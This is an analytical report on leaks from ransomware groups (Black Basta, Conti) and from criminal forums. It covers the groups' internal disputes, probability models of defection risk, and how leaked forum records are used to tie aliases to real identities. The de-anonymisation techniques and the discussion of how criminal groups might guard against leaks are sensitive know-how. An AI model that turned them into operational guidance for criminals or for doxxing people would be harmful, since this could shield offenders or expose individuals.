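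The Record's *Black Basta is latest ransomware group to be hit by leak* notes that nothing in the files shows who captured them, and says it could have been a member, an independent researcher or a covert police operation. Trellix suggests a competitor as another possibility. No public evidence points to any particular rival or police force. The simplest explanation for the access, the tone and the old messages is a former administrator with a grievance. An intruder posing as one would also explain them, so the leaker's identity and real motive remain unknown.

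### Pay, arrests and distrust

*Behind Black Basta* (Yoshikawa, Kasuya et al., 2025), a Japanese security company's study of the chats, concludes that quarrels over money created deep distrust and may have contributed to the leak. In April 2024 a member called nickolas complained to gg that a team had collected three payouts using methods he had set up and had given him nothing. He had learned of the payouts from a supplier. Gg replied that nickolas had said the team was on its own, which gg took to mean that nickolas had left.

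Gg was also preparing to cut out one of his most important people, yy, the coder who had written Black Basta's ransomware. Yy received 10% of the ransoms, and had acquired a flat and a car and set up a few businesses on the side. Gg offered mecor 5% and a $100,000 bonus from the first victim to write a replacement, and told mecor to keep it from yy. He said he did not want researchers to be able to connect the new program to the old one. The change would also have halved the developer's share. Yy would have had a grievance if he had found out, but nothing shows that he did.

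The plan for a new program followed a May 2024 attack on Ascension, a large American hospital network. Tinker feared that the authorities would treat the attack as terrorism if a patient died, and wrote that he did not want to go to hell if a child with a heart defect died. Gg expected the FBI to come after the group and thought it would have to abandon the brand. According to SecurityWeek's summary, the researcher BushidoToken concluded that Black Basta handed over a decryption tool and deleted the stolen data, apparently without being paid. But Trellix found that the tool did not work properly and that the group had still meant to charge for the data before it put the case on hold. Gg told mecor that he had already squeezed everything he could out of Black Basta, and he was looking for a way to leave the brand nine months before the leak.

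Messages from the same months also show fear of the police. On 6 May, after reading about the police operation against LockBit, gg wrote that the same could happen to his own group "at any moment" and that it needed to delete all its old chats. The leaked messages go back to the previous September, so either nobody deleted them or someone had already made a copy. When a contractor called sunortla had warned him in January that the chat was unsafe, gg had replied that it was encrypted and ran on the group's own server. Neither precaution protected the chat from a person with access to that server.

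In July, after gg returned from Armenia, he and chuck discussed false passports and a forged death certificate. Gg said he would work until Russia's war in Ukraine ended and then stop, and he advised chuck to do the same. On the morning of 16 September, a message signed "bio" arrived from yy's account. The writer had been in custody, had lost a car, and suspected that the person who exchanged the group's cryptocurrency had informed on him. Three hours later, gg warned a close associate that "some scum" might be leaking information about them.

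That warning more likely referred to someone talking to the police than to a leak of chats like the one ExploitWhispers made five months later, because it came so soon after bio's message. Sunortla had earlier said that a vengeful "rat" might leak files, but those files were probably malware and not chats, since Gg's reply mentioned another "crypter", someone who hides malware from antivirus software.

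Black Basta kept working despite the quarrels. In the autumn of 2023 it took two days to break into a Brazilian company, steal its data and encrypt its systems, according to Kela. The group also had two offices in Moscow, a weekly menu and New Year parties at expensive restaurants. The messages contain many reasons people might have wanted to leave or take revenge, but most of these existed while the business was doing well.

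### What was left for the leak to damage

Black Basta listed its last victim on 11 January 2025, a month before the leak. It appears to have kept up a normal pace until then and stopped suddenly. Intel 471, writing by early March, had recorded only eight victims that year and called this a slow start, but if all eight came from the leak site, the group listed them in eleven days. Between April and December 2022, it attacked at least 165 organisations, or six to seven in an average eleven days.

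This is compatible with PRODAFT's report that the group was inactive from the start of the year, because victims are listed some time after they are attacked. In the Brazilian case, 25 days passed between the first mention of the stolen login and the publication of the victim's details. Victims listed in early January could easily have been attacked in December.

PRODAFT blamed the inactivity on internal conflict, driven mainly by tramp, and said important members had left for other groups early in the year. It also reported that some operators had taken ransoms without providing working decryption tools. That would be ruinous for a ransomware group, since victims have little reason to pay if they do not expect to get their files back. ExploitWhispers made the same accusation, and PRODAFT may not have had a separate source for it. Halit Alptekin, PRODAFT's chief intelligence officer, later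 said that the chats do mention problems with encryption, but that operators may use such problems to damage a group's reputation during an internal conflict.

Trellix suggested that gg's arrest and the Ascension attack might explain the drop in activity. Both happened more than six months before the last listing, so they can explain why gg wanted to close the brand but not why it stopped in January. The departures fit the timing better, but the evidence for them is PRODAFT's account, since no chats from those weeks are public.

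The group had stopped before the leak, so the leak cannot have been the cause, but it could still have prevented a recovery. The group's leak site went offline soon after the leak, and Jambul Tologonov, a researcher at Trellix, said the group could hardly reuse its hosting companies, tools or cryptocurrency wallets without being recognised. Cloudflare's *Black Basta's blunder* (2025) describes how members shared sign-in details in the chat and reused passwords across several accounts. The archive also contained mecor's detailed design for the new ransomware, which undid much of the secrecy gg had wanted.

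But gg's people had more than four months after the last leaked message to change their servers and tools. They had done this before, when they decided after Ascension to replace their SIM cards, servers and VPNs. The leak probably made it harder to revive the Black Basta name and to disguise a successor. It is unlikely to have ended a business that would otherwise have continued, because the leader had wanted to drop the brand since May and the attacks had already stopped.

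### Where the members went

By most accounts, Black Basta's people moved to Cactus, another ransomware group. PRODAFT dated the first moves to before the leak. Trend Micro, a security company, found that attackers deploying the two groups' ransomware used the same BackConnect malware, a tool for controlling a victim's computer remotely. According to The Hacker News' *Black Basta Ransomware Leader Added to EU Most Wanted*, the number of victims listed on Cactus's site jumped in February 2025, as Black Basta's site went offline.

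The security company ReliaQuest also considered Cactus the most probable destination. The Hacker News' *Former Black Basta Members* (2025) reports that ReliaQuest based this on a message in which gg mentioned a payment of 500,000 to 600,000 to Cactus. The message dates from September 2024 or earlier, so it shows that the groups did business together before anyone is known to have moved. Trellix found other ties between the groups. MG, the head of the Cactus team, apparently planned to fly to Armenia to rescue gg, and was also the associate whom gg warned about "some scum" in September.

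This closeness makes Cactus a natural destination for Black Basta's people, but it also weakens the evidence from shared malware, because partners may share tools without anyone switching groups. The jump in Cactus's victims is more persuasive because its timing fits such a move. If Black Basta's people caused the jump, they did not stay visible for long, since Cactus named no new victims between March 2025 and at least June.

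The evidence for other suggested destinations is weaker. ReliaQuest mentioned BlackLock as a possibility. CPO Magazine named Akira, but it also treated Nefedov and tramp as two different people, so it is a weak source on the group's membership. Some members hardly needed to move. Tinker was already negotiating for BlackSuit, another successor to Conti, while working for gg, and one of Black Basta's offices seems to have had its own ransomware, Rhysida.

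Nobody has publicly identified a new group made up largely of the same people, so "breakup" is a better description than "rebrand". But gg had set out to build a successor that nobody could connect to Black Basta, and if he succeeded, outsiders would be unable to tell the rebrand from a breakup.

### The hunt for the leader

ExploitWhispers said gg was Oleg Nefedov, but American authorities had been after Nefedov since before the leak. He was arrested in Yerevan in June 2024 at their request. An Armenian court had 72 hours to rule on his detention. According to local reports cited by Intel 471, the time ran out at 4 p.m. on 24 June, his lawyer asked for a 15-minute adjournment, and Nefedov walked out of the court. The judge later faced disciplinary action for holding the hearing too late. Gg told chuck that he had called a powerful friend and that Russian officials had arranged a "green corridor"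 to get him out. Both accounts may be true, but the only evidence for the second is gg's own claim.

In January 2026 German police publicly named Nefedov, then 35, as the suspected founder and leader of Black Basta, and he appeared on the wanted lists of Europol and Interpol. The German notice, reproduced by Dissent (2026) in *Former Conti member, now known as “Devman,” added to Interpol’s wanted list*, lists tramp, gg and AA among his aliases. The police accuse him of extorting more than 100 companies in Germany and about 600 elsewhere. They asked the public where he was and which accounts he now used, but said they already knew of the Black Basta and Conti leaks and did not need information about them. Ransomware experts quoted in CyberScoop's *Black Basta’s alleged ringleader identified as authorities raid homes of other members* said investigators already knew his role, so the leak did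 not identify him to prosecutors, though it may have given them useful evidence.

Police also searched the homes of two suspected members in western Ukraine, whom they accused of stealing passwords for the group. CyberScoop calls the men Russian nationals, while The Record's *Police raid homes of alleged Black Basta hackers, hunt suspected Russian ringleader* calls them Ukrainians. If The Record is right, they are further evidence that the war did not turn every Ukrainian against a gang run from Moscow. Mecor was also Ukrainian, and gg had offered to help him move to Russia.

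The title of Dissent's article repeats a claim that Nefedov had returned as Devman, a ransomware actor, but Dissent withdrew the claim for lack of proof. Devman has said that encrypting hospitals is acceptable, which would be surprising from gg after his alarm over Ascension. German police believe Nefedov is in Russia, and by early December 2026 there were no public reports of his arrest.

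## Why large groups struggle to prevent defection

Conti and Black Basta gave many people reasons to betray them, though nobody has shown that a serving member leaked either group's chats. Good management can reduce the risk of leaks in groups that large but not remove it. The more members a group has, the more likely at least one will leak, even if each is quite loyal.

### How the risk grows with size

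Suppose each of n members has the same probability p of leaking in a given year, and one member's decision does not affect another's. Each member stays silent with probability 1 − p, so all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each member independently has a 2% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is about 6% for a group of three, 17% for nine (the number of active accounts in The Gentlemen's leaked chats) and 87% for 100 (roughly the size of Conti's salaried staff). The 2% is an assumption for illustration, since nobody has measured the real rate. The result changes little if the same average risk is spread unevenly. If ten angry members of the group of 100 each had a 20% chance of leaking and the other 90 had none, the chance of a leak would be 89%.

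The risk of a leak grows with time as it does with the number of people. Nine people who must keep quiet for five years have the same chance of a leak, about 60%, as 45 people who must keep quiet for one year. Turnover adds to the risk because people who leave can take copies with them, so the count should include former members who still hold something worth publishing. Conti had perhaps 100 employees at a time, but its Jabber logs from a twenty-month period contain about 450 user IDs.

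A crude check against Conti's history suggests that public leaks by members may well be rarer than the 2% assumption implies. The only member known to have published Conti's files is m1Geelka, the affiliate who posted its training materials in August 2021. One leak from about 100 people over twenty months is a rate of about 0.6% a year, which would give a group of 100 a 45% chance of a leak each year. Counting Conti's affiliates as well as its 100 or so employees would lower the rate further. However, a single leak is far too little to estimate a rate from, and this count leaves out members who talked privately to the police.

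### When many members have the same reason to leak

The assumption that members decide independently fails when a common shock, such as a war, affects many of them at once. Suppose that 25 of a group's 100 members share a nationality, and that a war raises each one's yearly probability of leaking from 2% to 10%. The chance that at least one of the 25 leaks within a year rises from about 40% to 93%. If the other 75 members stay at 2%, the chance of at least one leak from the whole group is about 98%.

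Nobody has identified a Ukrainian member who leaked Conti's files after the invasion, but this is only weak evidence against the estimate that each person has a 10% chance of leaking per year. At that rate, 25 people would have a 93% chance of producing a leak in a full year, but only 48% in three months. Conti closed within three months of the invasion, so a leak was about as likely as not. The number of Ukrainians in Conti is also unknown.

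A shock that affects many members at once makes a group's past a poor guide to future defections. Almost all of the period behind the 0.6% estimate came before the war, so a Conti manager who relied on it in March 2022 would have been using a peacetime rate. A shock can also be financial. In February 2022, frances told staff that there was no money for wages, which gave many people the same grievance on the same day.

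Higher pay is a good defence against that kind of grievance because it removes some of the reason for leaking and gives the member more to lose. Conti could have afforded it. An extra $1,000 a month for 100 employees comes to $1.2 million a year, while a 20% share of its 2021 ransoms would have brought in roughly $36 million.

Pay is less effective at preventing defections driven by conviction. A raise gives members more to lose by acting on a conviction but doesn't remove their reason for acting, so a person who believes that their employer is helping an army attack their country has the same objection at $3,000 a month as at $2,000. Money can still outweigh a conviction that is weak or that a person prefers not to think about. Mecor, a Ukrainian, took work from Black Basta's leader in Moscow two years into the war. But a group cannot easily tell in advance which members money will sway.

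### Estimates from other conspiracies

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate p from real conspiracies. He wanted to know whether a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure could have stayed secret for decades. In his model, the probability that a conspiracy of N people has failed after t years is

L = 1 − exp(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The expression for φ matches the formula for a group's yearly risk, and the exponential accumulates that risk over time. To find p, Grimes took three exposed scandals and assumed that each had at least an even chance of failing by the time it was exposed. For PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, he used 30,000 people and six years and got a p of about 4 in a million. For the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld treatment from black men with syphilis,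 6,700 people and 25 years gave almost the same result. For a scandal over unsound forensic work at the FBI, 500 people and six years gave 245 in a million.

Grimes calculated that, at the lowest of these values, a conspiracy could have at most about 2,500 members if it was to keep its risk of exposure below 5% for five years, and at most 125 to do so for a century. At the highest value, the five-year limit would fall to about 42 people.

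The model treats φ, a probability, as a rate, which is questionable. Because φ cannot exceed 1, even a conspiracy of a billion people would have only a 63% chance of failing in its first year. For 100 people and a p of 2%, the model gives a 58% chance, whereas using φ directly as the probability of failure gives 87%. The choice of method matters mainly for large groups, since the two results differ by only a fraction of a percentage point for three people.

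Other readers noticed that one of Grimes's graphs wrongly showed the total probability of exposure falling as conspirators died. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, pointed out that this was impossible, because a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced φt with the sum of the changing yearly risk over time. This did not change his main results, which assumed a constant number of conspirators, and Robbins agreed that the error made little difference to them.

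The choice of data is a bigger problem. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only conspiracies that were eventually exposed, which would make his p too high. But Grimes also counted whole institutions instead of the people who knew the secret, which makes p too low. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 staff knew enough about PRISM to expose it, p would be 100 times higher. Grimes accepted that his figures for N were too large and said he had chosen them to favour the conspirators. Because the size of each error is unknown, the final estimates could be too high or too low.

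Hagen also reports that the philosopher M Dentith objected that none of the three people who exposed these scandals had taken part in the wrongdoing. They were insiders in the institutions but not in the conspiracies. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, reported misconduct by others in the FBI laboratory where he worked. Similarly, Danylo could get at Conti's records without belonging to the group. A count of members therefore leaves out some of the people who might leak.

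The next table applies the simple formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, to all of these values of p.

| Yearly p for each member | 3 members | 9 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% (Grimes, lowest) | 0.001% | 0.004% | 0.04% |
| 0.0245% (Grimes, highest) | 0.07% | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.6% (crude estimate from Conti) | 1.8% | 5% | 45% |
| 2% (assumed) | 6% | 17% | 87% |

The results for 100 members range from almost nothing to near certainty, so the formula cannot predict when a particular gang will leak. It does show that, as long as the risk is low, doubling a group's size roughly doubles its risk. Criminals probably belong towards the bottom of the table, since they have no career or pension to protect and many have already broken rules for money. But they also have more to fear from exposure than a civil servant.

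A single leak does not necessarily end a ransomware group, although Grimes assumed that it ends a conspiracy. These groups advertise their existence on their own leak sites, but they need to keep names, servers, payment addresses and plans secret. The damage from a leak therefore depends on what the leaker was able to copy. Conti's training manual leaked in 2021, and the group had its busiest month on record that November.

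### What one member can reveal

Suppose that five of a group's 100 members can copy the whole chat server, while the rest can copy only their own conversations. If each member has a 2% chance of leaking in a given year, there is an 87% chance that somebody leaks something that year, but only about a 10% chance that one of the five leaks the whole archive. A large group should therefore expect small leaks much more often than big ones.

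Conti's messages fit this picture fairly well. Cornell and colleagues used a translated copy of the Jabber logs with 168,740 messages and 450 user IDs, which differ slightly from Gray and colleagues' totals. The median user wrote to two others and received messages from three. Fewer than 2% of the possible sender-recipient pairs had any messages, and a typical pair among those had only five. The average number of contacts was much higher, at 8.8, because a few users were in touch with a great many people.

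A typical member who published their own messages would therefore have exposed two or three colleagues, but the holder of a central account could have exposed far more. On 22 October 2021, the user of an account called defender began telling people how to connect to a new server address. The logs contain 168 copies of this message, 139 of them sent within four minutes. Defender sent 148 of the copies and received 20, apparently from people quoting the message back. Anyone who controlled that account could have compiled a list of much of the active membership within minutes.

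These figures cover only direct messages, so they understate what an ordinary member could see. Any of the 160 users in the Rocket.Chat channel where members argued about the war could presumably have copied the discussion. Affiliates had access to the training manual because they needed it for their work. Conti kept private conversations fairly separate but widely shared the working knowledge that m1Geelka published.

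An infiltrator who can read the whole server can quickly identify the most important people. Cornell and colleagues divided the record into four periods and ranked users by how often they joined conversations. The busiest quarter of users appeared soon after observation began, no matter where in a period it started. Less active users kept appearing until the end, often in bursts. An early leak would therefore expose most of the core but miss many junior workers, some of whom would not yet have joined.

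Who messaged whom in Conti also changed a great deal. Two-week snapshots of these contacts had an average correlation of 0.43 when they came from the same period and 0.09 when they came from different periods, where 1 would mean an identical pattern and 0 no relationship. Some of the last change between periods reflects people moving to a server whose messages are not in the logs. Even so, Conti kept finding victims while its working relationships changed, which suggests that it could replace most of its people.

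In a 2026 article in the Journal of Cybersecurity, Manatova, McGrath and Camp analysed Conti's resilience, or how hard the group would be to break up. According to Cornell and colleagues, the three researchers grouped messages into conversations and combined the whole twenty months into one network. A combined network can contain a chain of contacts that never existed at any one time, because one person in it left before another arrived. The group may therefore look better connected, and harder to break up, than it was in any given month.

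### Secrecy against coordination

If contact between members is dangerous, a group is safest when its members never communicate, but then it could not attack anyone. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, asked which pattern of contacts best balances secrecy with the flow of information. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) explains that this approach scores each possible network on secrecy and on how well information travels, then multiplies the two scores. A network that does very badly on one measure therefore scores badly overall, however well it does on the other.

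One measure of how well a group shares information is 1 divided by the number of steps between the two members who are furthest apart. If all 100 members of a group talk to one another, that distance is one step and the score is 1, but the group has 4,950 links that an outsider could detect. If they all talk only to one central member, the distance is two steps and the score falls to 1/2, but there are only 99 links to detect.

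Lindelauf and colleagues found that, if every member is equally likely to be exposed, the best network is one where all members are in contact with each other, provided outsiders are unlikely to detect a link. If outsiders are likely to detect one, it is better for members to connect only through one central person. But if well-connected members are more likely to be exposed, that central person becomes a liability, and the best networks are rings with some extra links, wheels, and loose collections of cells.

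The model covers outsiders who detect people or messages, whereas a defector already knows where the damaging material is. That makes a central person even more dangerous to the group, because a colleague knows who that person is and the police would have to find out.

Members also create trust by giving one another information about themselves. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) analyzes this practice. A criminal cannot sue a partner who cheats. But if Ann has told Bob something incriminating about herself, he can punish her for letting him down, so she has a reason to cooperate. The drawback is that catching Bob also leads the police to Ann.

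In one example, a group has four people. Each person who confides in someone else brings the group a benefit of 1, and each arrest does it a harm of 2. The police have a one in four chance of catching A, and the same chance of catching B. If A confides in B, the police can also reach A by catching B. This adds an arrest only if they catch B and would otherwise have missed A, which has a probability of 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/16. The expected harm is twice that, or 3/8. The benefit is greater, so A should confide in B, and B in A for the same reason.

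C and D are at greater risk. If the police have a 30% chance of catching each of them, they do best to confide in each other, for a loss of 0.42 each. Confiding in A or B would raise that to 0.61, because A and B hold each other's secrets and the arrest of either would expose both A and B. But if the risk to C and D is 60%, they do better to confide in A or B, for a loss of 0.35 instead of 0.48. A or B becomes the better choice once the risk passes 7/16, or about 44%. In general, Baccara and Bar-Isaac found that people who face similar risks should either keep their secrets to themselves or share them in pairs. When the risks are very different, the one or two safest people should hold the secrets of those in most danger.

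A ransomware leader in Russia, out of reach of Western police, is an obvious person to hold everyone's secrets. Gg held this position in Black Basta, but whoever copied the chats obtained other members' secrets while he was still free. The model applies less well when someone can steal a person's secrets without arresting them.

Written records make the problem harder, and illegal groups keep surprisingly many of them. In *The terrorist's dilemma*, Shapiro (2013) draws on more than a hundred terrorists' autobiographies and the internal papers of al-Qaeda in Iraq to argue that leaders since the 1880s have had to choose between controlling their members and keeping their secrets. Because leaders and followers want different things, leaders use reports and accounts to keep followers in line, but those records can also be used as evidence against the group.

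Shapiro's essay *The Business Habits of Highly Effective Terrorists* (2013) gives examples of record-keeping in terrorist groups. Members of the Red Brigades, an Italian group of the 1970s and 1980s, said they had spent more time accounting for their activities than training or preparing attacks. Al-Qaeda in Iraq kept spreadsheets of salary payments to hundreds of fighters. In the 1990s an al-Qaeda commander complained that an explosives expert had not handed in his receipts from a family trip. Conti's payroll reports and requests for wages served much the same purpose as these records.

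The same tension exists in business crime. *Strong by concealment?* (2019), a study of fourteen illegal Dutch cartels, found that the participants communicated often and at length, and that their need for trust and communication made concealment harder. Yet cartels can go undetected for years or decades, so frequent communication does not make exposure inevitable, at least when the participants are a few firms that all profit from the arrangement.

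### What the defences cost

Dividing a group into small cells is an old defence against leaks. Italian partisans in the Second World War knew one another in groups of two or three, according to a history that Baccara and Bar-Isaac quote. If a group of 100 people splits into twenty cells of five, and each member has a 2% chance of leaking in a year, the chance that somebody leaks that year is still 87%. But a leaker can expose only the five people in their cell, and the chance of a leak from any particular cell is about 10%.

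Cells make it harder to share skills and to combine several people's work on one victim, as affiliates of The Gentlemen often did. Somebody also has to pass work and money between cells, and that person can expose all of them. The cells' records have to be kept separate too. Gg limited knowledge of his new ransomware to himself and mecor, but they discussed it in the same chat system as everything else.

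Deleting old messages would reduce the damage from a leak without making one less likely. Conti's Jabber server carried about 122 messages a day in its last three months. If the group had kept only the latest 30 days, someone who copied the server at the end of February 2022 would have obtained about 3,600 messages, or 2% of the archive that Danylo published. Deletion would have helped less against an intruder who had been copying messages for years, and not at all against a member who kept screenshots.

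If a group deletes its records, it has no evidence to settle a dispute over pay, like the one between nickolas and gg. Deletion could therefore cause the grievances that lead people to leak. A group could keep only its financial records, but these are among the most useful records for investigators, as Conti's requests for wages proved to be.

Groups vet recruits to lower each member's yearly chance of leaking. If vetting halved that chance from 2% to 1%, a group of 100 would still have a 63% chance of a leak each year, about the same as if it had kept the 2% rate and halved its size. Careful checks also slow recruitment, which was a serious drawback for Conti because it had low pay and high turnover. A thorough check requires a recruit's real name, so the group ends up with a file that could identify its members if it leaked.

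Vetting recruits for commitment also has problems. Shapiro quotes the alleged chief of Black September, a Palestinian militant group, who wrote that "diehard extremists are either imbeciles or traitors." Groups also cannot predict, when they hire someone, how that person will react to a later war.

Conti sometimes hired people who did not know what its business was. This had some advantages, because people who don't know they are part of a crime have no reason to confess to it and probably have little worth leaking. But they never agreed to take part, so they may be more shocked than a willing criminal when they find out. Gray and colleagues found that these employees were a recurring problem for Conti's managers.

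Threats work best among people who know a lot about one another. Washington Monthly's *How violence is a source of trust* (2013) describes the argument of the scholars Thomas Schelling and Diego Gambetta that two criminals who know of each other's violence can trust each other more because either could ruin the other. This works badly among people who know one another only by alias. A manager cannot easily threaten someone whose name and address he does not know, and if he collects them, a leak of his files would do far more damage.

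Punishment may also turn the remaining members against the leadership. David Ervine, a former bomb maker for the Ulster Volunteer Force, a loyalist paramilitary group in Northern Ireland, told Shapiro that its leaders had let harmful acts go unpunished because they needed to keep their members' support. Grimes argues that when conspirators get rid of one another, fewer people are left to talk, but panic and disunity make each of them more likely to do so. A frightened member may also decide that going to the police is safer than staying.

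Recruiting members from a single country could protect a group from leaks caused by a war between its members' countries. In the earlier example, a group without the 25 affected members would have a 78% chance of a leak during the war instead of 98%. Members from the same country may also have friends or relatives in common. Washington Monthly notes that criminals have traditionally relied on family because they find relatives easier to trust. No study seems to have tested whether ransomware groups whose members share a nationality leak less.

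Recruiting from a single country shrinks the pool of recruits and exposes every member to the same shocks. If the government that had tolerated the group began arresting hackers, or called up men of their age for the army, all 100 members might have a reason to defect, not just 25. Even if each member's yearly chance of defecting, p, rose only from 2% to 3%, the group's yearly risk of at least one defection would rise from 87% to 95%.

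LockBit's declaration of neutrality in 2022 was a much easier defence. It removed one reason for the group's Ukrainian affiliates to turn against it, but did not prevent the 2025 breach.

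## Leaked member databases of criminal forums

Even a ransomware group that guards its own records does not control the forums where its members hold accounts. A criminal forum is a website where people who know one another only by alias trade stolen data, malware and access to company networks. Groups also recruit there, as The Gentlemen did on BreachForums.

Criminals need forums because they cannot take a cheat to court. Someone who wants to pay a stranger $1,000 for access to a company's network can check the seller's rank, old posts and reviews. Many forums also offer escrow, in which an administrator holds the money until the buyer confirms that the access works. If the two disagree, the administrator reads their messages, decides who gets the money and may ban the loser. All of this depends on trust in the administrator. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that in February 2021 someone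 took over an administrator's account at a forum called Crdclub and used it to steer members to a fraudulent money transfer service.

Criminal forums accumulate records on everyone who uses them, whichever group they work for. A reputation takes years to build, so members keep the same account, and administrators need members' messages to settle disputes. In spring 2026, two ransomware services, VECT and The Gentlemen, offered affiliate programmes through a forum called Breached, according to KELA's *The BreachForums Succession Wars* (2026). TeamPCP, a group that tampers with widely used open-source software, sold data there. One copy of Breached's database could therefore have exposed people from all three groups.

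### What a dump contains

The email address is often the most useful field, because people reuse it. KELA's *Raidforums Leaked Database* (2023) describes the records of nearly 479,000 members of RaidForums, an English-language forum for stolen data. Almost 70% had registered with Gmail, and fewer than 5% with Proton Mail, a service that advertises privacy. KELA found that four of the ten members who posted most, excluding administrators, had used addresses that also appeared in other leaks. One of them, with the username "troubled", had an address exposed in a 2017 dump of another forum and went on using it on three more forums.

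An IP address identifies an internet connection. An internet provider can tell the police which customer was using it at a given time, while a researcher can usually get only a rough location. Many criminals connect through a VPN, which replaces their address with one that many customers share. Forums can also hide addresses. TechRadar's *Hacking hub BreachForums hit by data breach* reports that about 70,000 of the nearly 324,000 records in a January 2026 dump had usable IP addresses. Most of the rest had loopback addresses, which a computer uses to refer to itself and which identify nobody.

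Forums normally store each password as a hash, a scrambled version that nobody can directly reverse. Someone with the hash can still guess passwords, scramble each guess and look for a match. Guessing is slow with Argon2, the method BreachForums used, but fast with MD5, an older method used by the Russian forum YouHack. In November 2026, data from a 2013 breach of YouHack reappeared online with 7.2 million pairs of email addresses and passwords, according to TechRadar's *A 2013 hack of a Russian cybercrime forum*.

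An unusual password can identify someone. Krebs on Security's *Meet Rey, the Admin of ‘Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters’* (2025) describes how Rey, who helped run an extortion group, posted a screenshot showing an old 15-character password. A company that tracks breaches had seen that password with only one email address, which belonged to a BreachForums account under another alias. Malware on Rey's computer had exposed the password, but a password guessed from a forum's hash would have made the same link.

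Private messages can show what a member bought and from whom, and how to reach them elsewhere. Intruders who broke into Verified, a Russian-language forum, in January 2021 took tens of thousands of messages, some with private Jabber contacts and details of Bitcoin deposits. Payment records link an alias to money, and according to SC Media's *Stolen BreachForums data on sale*, a copy of the first BreachForums database included members' payments for ranks and forum credits.

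A dump also contains many people who have committed no crime. Have I Been Pwned's *BreachForums (2026) Data Breach*, a page from a service that tells people whether their data has leaked, counts 711,000 email addresses in the newest BreachForums dump. *Война за трон криминального интернета* (Antipov, 2026) puts the forum's membership at about 380,000. If each member had one address, about 330,000 of the addresses belonged to people who appear only in posts and messages, many of whom were probably victims of data theft. Many members also never posted. The share was 63% in the RaidForums dump, though KELA's own archive of that forum suggests a figure closer to 46%.

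### From an alias to a person

The simplest way to identify someone is to find the same unusual detail in two places. Maza, also called Mazafaka, was an exclusive Russian-language forum whose member list leaked in March 2021. Krebs on Security (2024) used the list to identify Djamix, a member who gave other hackers legal advice. Someone had used Djamix's forum email address to register websites under the name of a man from Sochi. A phone number from those registrations led to the man's Facebook profile, which gave his number on ICQ, an old messaging service. The leaked Maza table listed the same ICQ number for Djamix.

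That is strong evidence of who Djamix was, but it doesn't establish what he was doing on the forum. Photographs on the profile showed the man in the uniform of a Russian military intelligence unit. Mark Rasch, a former cybercrime prosecutor, told Krebs that the man might have been watching the forum for the agency or might "just be a guy wearing a military uniform".

Krebs on Security's *Who Runs the Ransomware Group ‘The Gentlemen?’* (2026) traces the group's administrator, zeta88, to a probable real identity. Check Point had found that zeta88 previously used the name Hastalamuerte, and Intel 471 had registration records for both names. Hastalamuerte joined BreachForums in January 2025 from an IP address in the Russian city of Izhevsk, and zeta88 had joined an earlier version of the forum in August 2022 from a different address in the same city. Fewer than one in 200 Russians lives in Izhevsk,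 so the match supports Check Point's view that the two names belong to one person.

Hastalamuerte had also joined RaidForums in 2020 with a Proton Mail address. A lookup service linked that address to a phone number but showed only its last two digits, 04. In April 2020, Hastalamuerte posted a Telegram username on another forum, Nulled. Researchers found the permanent ID number behind the username, and a breach-tracking company linked that ID to a full Russian phone number also ending in 04. Hacked Russian government databases listed that number under the name of a 36-year-old man from Izhevsk.

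The trail is persuasive because two independent routes, one through IP addresses and one through a phone, both led to Izhevsk. The matching digits add a little support, since two unrelated numbers would share their last two digits about one time in 100. The case is still circumstantial. The man did not answer Krebs's requests for comment, and the phone evidence concerns accounts that Hastalamuerte used in 2020, five years before The Gentlemen appeared.

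Krebs credits the forum records to Intel 471 and does not say how the company got them. They could have come from published dumps, which cover RaidForums up to September 2020, the first BreachForums up to November 2022 and a later version up to August 2025. But companies like Intel 471 also have other sources, so the case does not prove that a dump exposed zeta88.

Leaked records fail to identify members when the details in them are false, shared or altered. Resecurity's *Doomsday for Cybercriminals* (2026) prints sample records from the January 2026 BreachForums dump. One staff member's email address is the word "invalid2" repeated. Two other staff accounts, ShinyHunters and 0, have the same IP address, which could mean that one person ran both or two people used the same VPN. Resecurity confirmed that some records were authentic but found that someone had edited or removed others, probably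 to protect the staff.

The people who publish a dump may alter it too. Whoever released the Maza list had edited and rearranged it, so Krebs could not tell which members had joined first. *Developing* (Dissent, 2023) reports that the administrator who posted the RaidForums data admitted that some users were missing. A criminal can also use a password from an old leak to take over a stranger's email account and register under that address. KELA raised this possibility for a RaidForums member whose address had appeared in a dump of Nulled two years before he joined, but it found no proof.

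Criminals who dox one another are unreliable sources on who is behind an account. The person behind the January 2026 dump attributed the account of N/A, a BreachForums administrator, to a teenager. That spring, the administrators of a successor forum said that N/A was a Bulgarian security specialist. These claims are compatible only if several people used the account, and neither may be true.

### Who published the dumps, and why

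| Forum | Date | Size | Released by | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked.to | August 2019 | 321,000 members | Hackers from RaidForums | Rivalry |
| Verified | January 2021 | Tens of thousands of private messages | Unknown intruders | Money |
| Maza | March 2021 | More than 3,000 members | Unknown | Unknown |
| RaidForums | May 2023 | 479,000 members | Owner of a new forum, Exposed | Advertising |
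| BreachForums, 2022 data | For sale July 2023, published July 2024 | 212,000 members | An anonymous seller, then emo | Money, then a grievance |
| BreachForums, 2025 data | January 2026 | 324,000 members | "James" | Unclear |
| BreachForums, 2026 data | November 2026 | About 380,000 members | Administrator of Breached | Rivalry |

Rivalry is the best-supported motive, because the leakers were competitors and often said so. *Hacker site's incriminating database published online by rival group* (Dissent, 2019) reports that RaidForums hackers published the database of Cracked.to, a competing forum, while its members were still discussing their crimes there. The newest BreachForums dump followed the same pattern. Diencracked, the administrator of Breached, called it retaliation against a "clone", according to *BreachForums gehackt* (Frank, 2026). Breached considers itself the rightful heir to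 the original BreachForums.

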